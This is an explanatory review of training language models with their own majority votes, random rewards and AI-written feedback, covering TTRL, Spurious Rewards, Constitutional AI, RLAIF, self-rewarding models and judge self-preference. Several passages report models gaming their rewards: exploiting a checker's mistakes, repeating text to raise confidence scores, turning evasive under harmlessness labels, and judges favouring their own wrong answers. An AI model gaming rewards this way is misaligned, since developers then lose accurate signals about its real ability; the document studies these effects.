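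Mismatch can also develop during training. Before reinforcement learning, selecting among Mistral-7B's solutions with Math-Shepherd's reward model gave 37.3% accuracy on MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After Mistral had trained against a reward model of this kind, the majority vote was more accurate, at 42.3% compared with 41.1%. Wang, Li and colleagues concluded that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved Mistral, and suggested repeating the process with new labels.

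## Reinforcement learning from the model's own majority vote

A majority vote can also replace the reward model altogether. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the questions of a test without seeing their answers. For each question:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program collects the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
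3. Each solution with that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other solution earns 0.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the solutions.

The model goes through the questions many times and votes afresh each time, so its labels can improve as it does.

The best-known result is for AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 12.9% correctly before training and 40.2% afterwards, an increase from about 4 problems to about 12. Its score also rose from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC, an easier competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample from MATH. On graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B gained less. Its score rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

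Zuo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true test answers, which would normally count as cheating but should give about the best score that reinforcement learning can reach on those questions. The accuracy curve for voting came close to the one for the true answers. The paper gives no final figures for this comparison, but the gold answers evidently added little for this model on this test.

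The trained model also did better than the original model's majority vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B voted with 1,024 solutions per problem, the winning answers were right 50.8% of the time. After training, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. A model that had only learned to repeat the original majority answers could not have scored above 50.8%. The paper names the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are the ones that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.

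Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish solutions within the token limit rather than from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest. Since these scores are so close, the model was probably failing for some reason other than difficulty. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many were presumably cut off before they reached an answer. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose only to 39.2%.

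### Lucky hits

When training on AIME 2024 began, the majority vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. Most wrong answers therefore differed from the voted one, even when the vote was wrong, and correctly received a reward of 0.

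The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. If about 13% of the model's answers were right, a program that marked every answer wrong would be correct about 87% of the time but would teach the model nothing.

Suppose a weak model attempts Arnel's pencil problem eight times and never reaches the right answer, 5. Two solutions say 4, and the other six each give a different answer. GRPO takes each reward, subtracts the average reward for the problem and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each solution.

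| Final answer | Reward from the vote | Correct reward | Push from the vote | Push from gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 8, 10, 13, 40, 45 and 90 (one each) | 0 | 0 | −0.58 each | 0 |

Six of the eight rewards are correct, but training makes only the two solutions that say 4 more likely. With gold labels, every reward would be 0, no solution would be better than average, and the model would not change. If one of the other six solutions had said 5, the correct answer, voting would have made that solution less likely.

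Training can therefore be harmful even when reward accuracy is high. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, concludes that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. When the majority vote is wrong, the model can easily trigger the error by repeating the answer it already gives most often.

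### Why the favoured answer takes over

He and colleagues derive what repeated voting does to a model. They start from the usual goal in reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the current model. If the vote stays fixed and training reaches the best possible solution, the probability of every solution with the voted answer grows by a factor of e^(1/β). All the probabilities then shrink in proportion so that they add up to 1 again. If the voted answer starts with a share p of the model's solutions, its new share is

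p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. A favoured answer that starts with a share of 0.40 then rises to 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.60), or 0.64, after one round. Its share is 0.83 after the second round and 0.93 after the third.

The formula does not depend on whether the favoured answer is right. If it is right, three rounds raise the model's accuracy on the problem from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the right answer starts at 35%, the same three rounds reduce the right answer's share to 4%.

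This is sharpening, in which probability moves towards answers the model already favoured. He et al. prove that if the model's favourite answer never changes and each update raises its probability, that probability approaches 100%. Real updates go only part of the way to the ideal solution, and most of the paper's runs had no KL penalty, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than its speed. He et al. also extend the argument to rewards for confidence, but only sketch the proof.

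One experiment examined sharpening on individual problems by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems. The reward was the average log probability of a solution's tokens, so it measured confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, the model grew more confident, but the answer it gives when it always picks the most probable next token stayed right or stayed wrong. That answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

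The theorem's assumption must have failed on AMC, because a model that ends up repeating its original favourite answers can't beat its original vote by 17 points. The favourite answer to some problems must have changed. Training on one problem can alter the answers to others. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. The model then got two other problems right that it had been getting wrong.

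A larger test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training on these votes still improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Almost none of the labels were right, so the model must have learned something besides correct answers, perhaps to finish its solutions or to state the answer in the expected format.

### Early gains and later collapse

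He and colleagues also compared votes with gold labels on DAPO-17k, a much larger training set of about 17,000 problems. At first, Qwen3-1.7B-Base did as well with votes as with gold labels, or slightly better, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. As training with votes continued, the model's solutions agreed with one another more often, but fewer of them were right.

Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty delayed it by about 40 steps. When the researchers combined all the settings that had helped, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Training collapsed sooner with more votes, even though more votes should make each label more reliable. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for the whole first pass. The researchers suggest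 that a larger vote strengthens the push towards the majority answer. A 4-billion-parameter model also became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

Rewards for confidence need no voting, but each can go wrong in its own way:

| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
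| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Solutions became very short |
| Entropy (two versions) | High average confidence per token | Solutions filled up with repeated text |

The probability of a solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. At 90% per token, a 20-token solution has a probability of 12% and a 40-token solution only 1.5%. Averaging over tokens removes this bias against long solutions but creates another, because a model can raise its average by repeating a phrase whose next word is nearly certain.

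Collapse did not occur when the training set was small. He and colleagues ran 600 training steps on sets of different sizes. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but its accuracy fell with 512 or more. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half that with 512. The researchers think a small set leads to narrow changes that don't affect the model's general behaviour. This would help explain the success on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

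Average accuracy can also hold steady or rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, and sharpening changes these rates to 100% and 0%. Its average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, but it can no longer solve the second problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which three models trained on self-generated rewards lost 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

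Models differ in how long they can train before collapsing, which He et al. define as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model already fine-tuned on long worked solutions still had more than 80% of its rewards right at the end of the run. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with gold answers. He et al. therefore propose using the time to collapse to choose which model to train, since measuring it took less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They say that this test needs no gold labels, but checking whether fewer than 1% of rewards are correct does require them.

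### Checks from outside the model

Since a vote draws only on what the model already believes, the obvious remedy is a check that doesn't depend on those beliefs. He and colleagues tried a step in this direction with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 5 and 7 to make 26. A solution like 3 × 7 + 5 takes some searching to find but only arithmetic to check. The model wrote an expression and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it followed the rules and reached the target, and this judgment served as the reward.

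Two Qwen3 base models did much better with this reward than with a reward for confidence. Around step 200, the reward became less accurate as the models began to exploit the checker's mistakes, but its accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. The researchers class this as an external reward, although the checker was the model itself. Using a calculator as the checker would have tested their argument better. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

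Gupta and Joshi describe several studies in which a limited amount of outside information was enough. One method uses the proof checker Lean to test majority answers. For one of three models, this method averaged 35.40% across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for gold labels. In another study, gold labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In a third study, a checker helped even though only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were right. Weighting the votes by its verdicts beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

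### Random rewards

The 32 problems with wrong labels suggest that a model can improve without learning any correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea more thoroughly. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards on problems separate from the test, then measured its accuracy on MATH-500. The model's accuracy before training was 49.4%.

| A solution earns a reward if | Gain in points |
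|---|---|
| it has the gold answer | 29.1 |
| it has the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| it has a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| it wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Majority votes came within 2 points of gold labels, a difference of 10 problems out of 500. But coin tosses produced almost four-fifths of the gain from voting, so the votes' information about the answers may have contributed only about 6 points. The small gap is therefore not strong evidence that votes are nearly as good as gold labels.

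The results were very different for other models. OLMo2 improved substantially only with gold labels, and random rewards either didn't help Llama models or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also ran test-time reinforcement learning on ten models. It improved Qwen models but, with a few exceptions, not the others. This is hard to reconcile with the 15-point gain that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, though differences in the training settings may explain it.

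Random rewards can improve a model, even though they push each token's probability up as often as down and the pushes should cancel out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how GRPO's clipping rule can upset this balance. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set proportion from its starting value, say 20%, clipping blocks any push that would take it further away.

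A token that starts at a probability of 50% has clipping limits of 40% and 60%. Clipping blocks further increases above 60% and further decreases below 40%, so the token stays near 50%. A token that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping never blocks its increases. Clipping does block further decreases below 68%, so on average the token becomes more likely. This is how random rewards can also sharpen a model.

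### What the random rewards bring out

Researchers disagree about which habit becomes stronger in Qwen. Shao and colleagues point to writing code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python in its solutions, although it can't run the code. Its solutions were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. During training with uninformative rewards, the share of solutions with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping as the reason such habits grow.

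A quick calculation suggests that code explains only part of the gain. With 65% of solutions using code, these success rates give an overall accuracy of 49.4%, which matches the starting score. With 90% using code, accuracy is 57.6%, and with 100% it is 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, so the rest of the gain must come from better solutions within each style. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though that model almost never writes code.

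Wu and colleagues argue that the main cause is memorization. They showed models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the unfinished MATH-500 problems, so it had evidently seen many of them in its original training. The affected benchmarks include all three mathematics tests in Zuo and colleagues' main experiments. A model is likely to be confident about an answer it has memorized, so sharpening would make that answer more likely. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

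The prompt format also affects the measured gain from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when questions were in the official chat format, which the models had not learned to use. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it back to the accuracy it had without that format.

Wu and colleagues generated new five- and ten-step arithmetic problems so that memorized answers could not affect the results. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards and wrong majority labels produced at most small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones. Directly rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

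This is good evidence against random rewards as a general method, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of memorization. The correct rewards gave partial credit for nearly right answers, so they carried more detail than the usual 1 or 0. The model's confidence at each step also differs between long calculations and competition problems. According to the researchers' explanation of clipping, random rewards should have little effect when token probabilities are near 50%, whether or not the model has memorized anything. They also didn't report testing ordinary majority voting on these problems.

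*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability across possible outputs. It argues against contamination as an explanation because its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But a model can train on new problems and still recall the answers to old test questions. Gupta and Joshi list another possible explanation, that stronger models improve even with noisy rewards, and consider the question open.

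The starting model clearly matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical rollouts and random rewards, and one changed more than the other. When the experiments replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens, the results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the string. This suggests that the instruction can bring out a useful habit for random updates to reinforce. These accounts are partly compatible, because clipping may strengthen a habit, which could be writing code, recalling an answer or using the right format.

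Newer problems give a better idea of what voting adds. On AIME 2025, Shao and colleagues found that gold labels had a clear advantage, while the other rewards, including votes, changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba later ran test-time reinforcement learning with three Qwen3 models on AIME 2026 and the 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament, both held after those models came out. The training raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.3 points. These models had less to gain than a base model because they had already had extensive training in reasoning, but the improvements are still far smaller than the 27 points on AIME 2024.

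### A narrow lead over gold labels

In *TTPO*, the same researchers (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) report that a different way of using votes, which combines them with self-distillation, can beat gold labels. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem and takes a majority vote on the answer. Training then uses eight of the solutions, normally four that agree with the vote and four that disagree. For the solutions that agree, the model learns from a teacher that has seen the voted answer. GRPO makes the solutions that disagree less likely.

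This split occurs because a penalty can be correct even when the vote is wrong. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on AIME 2026, its votes were wrong on about 85% of the problems. But about 79% of the solutions that disagreed with a wrong vote were also wrong, so most of the penalties were correct.

In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues compared their method with on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which used gold labels. They tested on five competitions after training on a separate set of problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

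| Model | Before training | OPSD with gold labels | TTPO with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.6 | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.6 | 61.7 | 62.6 |

TTPO leads by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 points. The five competitions have roughly 150 problems in total, so even the largest lead amounts to little more than one problem. The researchers also saved four versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best test score, which makes the leads more uncertain. Besides using different labels, OPSD trains on one solution per problem and has no penalties, while TTPO trains on eight and concentrates on the tokens that seem most useful to learn from.

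Wang and colleagues ran a better control with Qwen3-1.7B, keeping TTPO's training method but replacing the votes with gold labels. They trained directly on AIME 2026, and the version with votes still scored higher. They explain that on hard problems, few or none of the model's solutions match the gold answer. When none match, the teacher has no solutions to work on and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, as when all eight attempts at Arnel's problem were wrong. A vote always produces some agreement, so training can continue.

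But the model may be learning more from the teacher's way of reasoning than from the voted answer. The teacher works in "thinking mode", reasoning at length before it answers, while the student does not. In an experiment on the separate training problems, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 37.8% to 46.5% when the teacher saw the voted answer, and to 45.8% when it saw no answer. Including the voted answer in the teacher's prompt therefore accounted for only 0.7 points of the 8.7-point gain. The vote presumably still decided which solutions to penalize, so this test doesn't measure everything that voting contributed.

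Results with thinking mode switched off support the same conclusion. TTPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's average in that mode from 9.5% to 34.7%, almost exactly the untrained model's score with thinking mode on. OPSD reached only 16.6%. TTPO seems to be very good at transferring a skill from one mode to the other, which doesn't require correct labels. The version with gold labels could do the same if it let the student learn from a teacher that had seen no answer whenever no solution matched the gold answer. Wang and colleagues did not report a comparison with that variant, and without it TTPO's lead is weak evidence that votes are better labels than gold answers.

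## Feedback from a model applying written principles

A majority vote works only when a program can compare short final answers. If someone asks a chatbot for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, 64 sampled replies will all differ, and none will contain a final answer to count. For requests like this, a developer can write principles describing what a good reply should do and have a model judge replies against them.

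### Critique, revision and comparison

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this idea at Anthropic to train an assistant to avoid harm. Their "constitution" was a list of 16 short principles. The first of two training stages produces text for fine-tuning:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply. Given the wifi request, it recommends an app for the job.
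2. The developer picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticize its answer on that basis. The model writes that hacking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The developer asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking.
4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are four revisions.
5. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

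The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised their responses without writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each prompt. Another model, usually a base model, reads the conversation, the two replies and one principle, such as a request to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". It then has to continue the text with "A" or "B". If it gives A a probability of 42% and B a probability of 28%, with the rest on other words, the label is those two probabilities scaled to add up to 100%, or 60% for A and 40% for B. A reward model learns from many such labels, and reinforcement learning then uses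 its scores to train the fine-tuned model.

These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, between the two replies' scores, while a 99% label corresponds to a gap of 4.6. Reasoning step by step before choosing made the judge more accurate, but it also moved nearly all its probabilities close to 0 or 100%. The researchers therefore limited those labels to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

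Too much training also made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurance to most of its answers, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### A comparison with human harmlessness labels

Crowd workers judged the constitutional assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is not clear evidence that the model's labels were better, because the workers who supplied the human labels had followed different instructions from the workers who tested the assistants.

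The first group had only looked for the more harmless reply. "I can't answer that" is harmless, so their choices probably taught the assistant to be evasive. The second group had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the assistant trained on human labels lost points for evasiveness that its labels had encouraged. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that growing evasiveness explains why the assistant's harmlessness rating fell late in training.

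The two assistants also started reinforcement learning from different models. The one trained on human labels started from a base model, whereas the constitutional assistant had already been trained on the revisions.

There is also little sign that the model judged harm more accurately than people did. On 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, models with up to 52 billion parameters were only approaching the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The advantage in the final comparison is therefore probably due in good part to the new instructions. A comparison with new human labels, collected with the same preference for candid refusals, would have been fairer.

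Written principles are easier to update than human labels. When Anthropic decided it disliked evasive answers, its older human labels were out of date, and replacing them would have meant hiring people to judge the replies again. With a constitution, the researchers could rewrite a principle and have the model relabel everything. They did this when the assistant became too accusatory, and its behaviour seemed to improve.

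Bai and colleagues removed the human labelling of harm, but people still supplied much of the training data. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts that invited harmful replies, and a model wrote the rest by imitating examples. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the model how to criticize and revise replies. The final reward model learned from one model-made harmlessness comparison for each of those prompts and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The assistant that wrote the critiques had also learned to be helpful from human judgments.

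### The same replies, judged by people and by a model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison at Google. They took pairs of replies that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used each one to train PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, being helpful in conversation and avoiding harm in conversation.

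Human raters compared the results with a baseline trained without reinforcement learning. For harm, they rated each reply separately and judged 64% of the baseline's replies harmless. Because people tend to prefer longer replies, the researchers also estimated the results for replies of equal length.

| Result (%) | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 71 | 73 |
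| Adjusted for length | 59 | 61 |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 63 | 64 |
| Adjusted for length | 61 | 61 |
| Harmless replies | 88 | 76 |
| Adjusted for length | 91 | 78 |

AI feedback and human feedback did about equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue. Raters who saw both versions chose the AI-feedback one 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. The summaries averaged 164 characters with AI feedback, 161 with human feedback and 132 for the baseline. The extra length accounts for more than half of the apparent gain over the baseline, but it inflated both results by the same amount.

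The 12-point lead on harmlessness is harder to explain. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier data collection, which probably rewarded evasiveness, but that should not have hurt the human-feedback model in this test, because an evasive reply still counts as harmless when raters judge it by itself. The reward model trained on AI labels was also slightly worse at predicting held-out human choices about harm, at 69.7% against 72.1%. Training with it still led to more harmless replies, which suggests that the old comparisons were a poor predictor of what the later raters would call harmful.

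Some details of the experiment may have helped AI feedback. For each trained model, the researchers shortlisted four versions from the training run and picked one using both a language model's judgments and their own reading. PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels on summaries 78% of the time, compared with 73–77% agreement among people, but the 78% covers only comparisons in which the annotator was highly confident, which are presumably easier.

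The judge was much larger than the model in training, so AI feedback could have been passing on the judge's greater ability. To test this, Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Extra-Small label the summaries. Raters preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the large judge's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. After adjusting for length, both rates were 59%.

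This is surprising because the small judge's labels were much worse. They matched the human choice only 62.7% of the time, and on 56% of pairs it picked the same position, usually the second, even after the researchers swapped the two summaries. Averaging the two orders probably reduced the effect of this position bias. If a judge gives whichever summary comes second an 80% chance, each summary ends up with (80% + 20%) / 2, or 50%. The reward model then learns almost nothing from that pair instead of learning a false preference.

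The researchers also tried removing the reward model. During training, the judge rated each new reply from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives 7 and 8 a 50% probability each, the score is 7.5. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same version of the model that training started from, so there was no stronger teacher. Raters preferred the trained model to the baseline 66% of the time, close to the 64% for human feedback, though the researchers report no direct comparison between those two models.

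Combining human and AI labels for summaries did not help. A model trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both sets of labels covered the same pairs, so the AI labels added no new examples. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting far more AI labels than human ones, since they estimate that an AI label costs about $0.06, less than a tenth as much as a human one.

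### When the judge is stronger than the teacher

Many open models have been fine-tuned on demonstrations, which are example answers to imitate, and then trained with AI feedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the demonstrations often came from GPT-3.5, while the feedback came from the stronger GPT-4. The feedback might therefore have helped only by making up for poor demonstrations.

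"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" fine-tuned several open base models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of a set of prompts. GPT-4 then chose between pairs of answers to the other 90%, and the models trained on its choices. For most of the base models, this raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, with no feedback, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in GPT-4's place.

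A toy problem in the paper shows how this can happen. There are 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. If the judge compares only the student's answers, it can push the student towards the best of them, but not towards an answer the student never gives. Copying the teacher moves the student directly to the 80th percentile.

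GPT-4 also scored the final test, which may have favoured the models trained to imitate it.

The stronger-teacher effect could explain Lee and colleagues' result on harmlessness, for which they report no test with a small judge. It does not explain their result on summaries, because the small judge's labels worked nearly as well as the large one's. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People's choices may add something that their hurried demonstrations lack.

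### Models that train their own judges

If a model can judge its own replies, training might improve the judging as well as the writing. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested this with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. Each further round worked as follows:

1. The model writes four replies to each new prompt.
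2. It scores each reply from 0 to 5 by a written rubric that covers relevance, completeness, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores.
3. The developer pairs the highest-scoring reply with the lowest and discards ties.
4. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other without a separate reward model.

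The first self-rewarding round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% after the first round and to 20.44% after the second. The model improved on most kinds of request but not on mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that the method mostly helps a model use its existing knowledge, and they expect the gains to level off.

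These results provide little evidence of how the model's judgments compare with people's, because the experiment did not include a model trained on new human labels for the same replies. The experiment also relied on human input beyond the small starting set, because the new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, a separate chat model that Meta had trained on a very large set of human preferences.

Later work has looked at where the improvement stops. *CREAM* (2024) reports that in models with about 7 billion parameters, gains can fade after several rounds. It attributes this to a buildup of errors in the model's scoring, and proposes trusting a preference less when successive versions of the model disagree about it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, a method in which the model also judges its own judgments, so that its judging is trained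 directly too.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for a simplified case in which the reward is the log probability of the model's own reply. This case amounts to sharpening and involves no written rubric, so the guarantees can't show whether a model applies a rubric well.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a judge without relying on its first opinion of which reply is better. A model answers an instruction, then writes a similar instruction and answers that too. The program labels the first answer as better because the second was written for a different instruction. If the original instruction is to plan a three-day trip to Rome and the altered one is to plan a business trip to Milan, the second answer may be excellent but is wrong for the person going to Rome.

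The judge then reasons about each pair 15 times. The researchers keep one line of reasoning that reaches the right verdict, drop the pair if there is none, and fine-tune the original model on what remains. The improved judge produces the reasoning for the next round. Asking a model for a deliberately bad answer was less effective, scoring 80.7 on RewardBench against 83.8.

Llama 3 70B's RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3 after five rounds of training without human preferences. After one round it scored 83.9, while the same kind of judge trained on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-labelled examples, scored 85.6 and peaked at 87.0 with more rounds. This is one of the better results for training without human preferences, but its advantage over human labels depends on how the human data is used. A conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2, also from Llama 3 70B, scored 88.8.

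Results also differed by subject, which the totals don't show. The self-taught judge scored 84.2 on difficult chat questions, while the same kind of judge trained on human labels scored at most 77.2. On reasoning, the self-taught judge scored only 81.0 after five rounds, below the human-labelled judge's best of 87.8 and the conventional reward model's 90.7. The self-labelled Claude assistant showed a similar split.

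The judge wasn't entirely self-taught, because Mixtral, a different open model, wrote all the answer pairs and the first round of judgments. The training sets also used different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label source. On a separate test of agreement with human judgments, the judge improved only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

### Self-preference

A model that judges its own work might be biased towards it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reviews early findings that language models favour their own text, and later findings that models better at recognizing their own text favour it more. But a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

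*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate the two cases. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers measured bias only on pairs with exactly one correct answer.

When the strongest models chose their own answer to a MATH-500 problem, they were right to do so about 95% to 97% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one of the two. Suppose exactly one answer is correct in each of 100 pairs, and the judge's own answer is correct in 95 of them. If the judge picks its own answer in 92 of those 95 pairs and in 4 of the other 5, it picks itself 96 times and is right in 96% of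 those cases. But it still misses 80% of its own mistakes.

That failure still need not be favouritism. A model that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the difference:

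self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance on average, and other models' 34%. Only the 20-point difference can count as self-preference, and it comes from just 20 problems. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33% and other models' about 38%, so it did not favour its own. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control.

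The remaining self-preference is concentrated in larger models. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions about many subjects, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. Roytburg and colleagues found similar results when they used only answers with the same error as the judge's own, so the judge was probably not just repeating its earlier mistake. They suggest that a persuasive style learned in training may be responsible. The results for open-ended tasks such as translation are less certain because other language models decided which answer was better.

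Chen and colleagues found that judges corrected themselves more often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues could not consistently confirm this with the control in place, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning.

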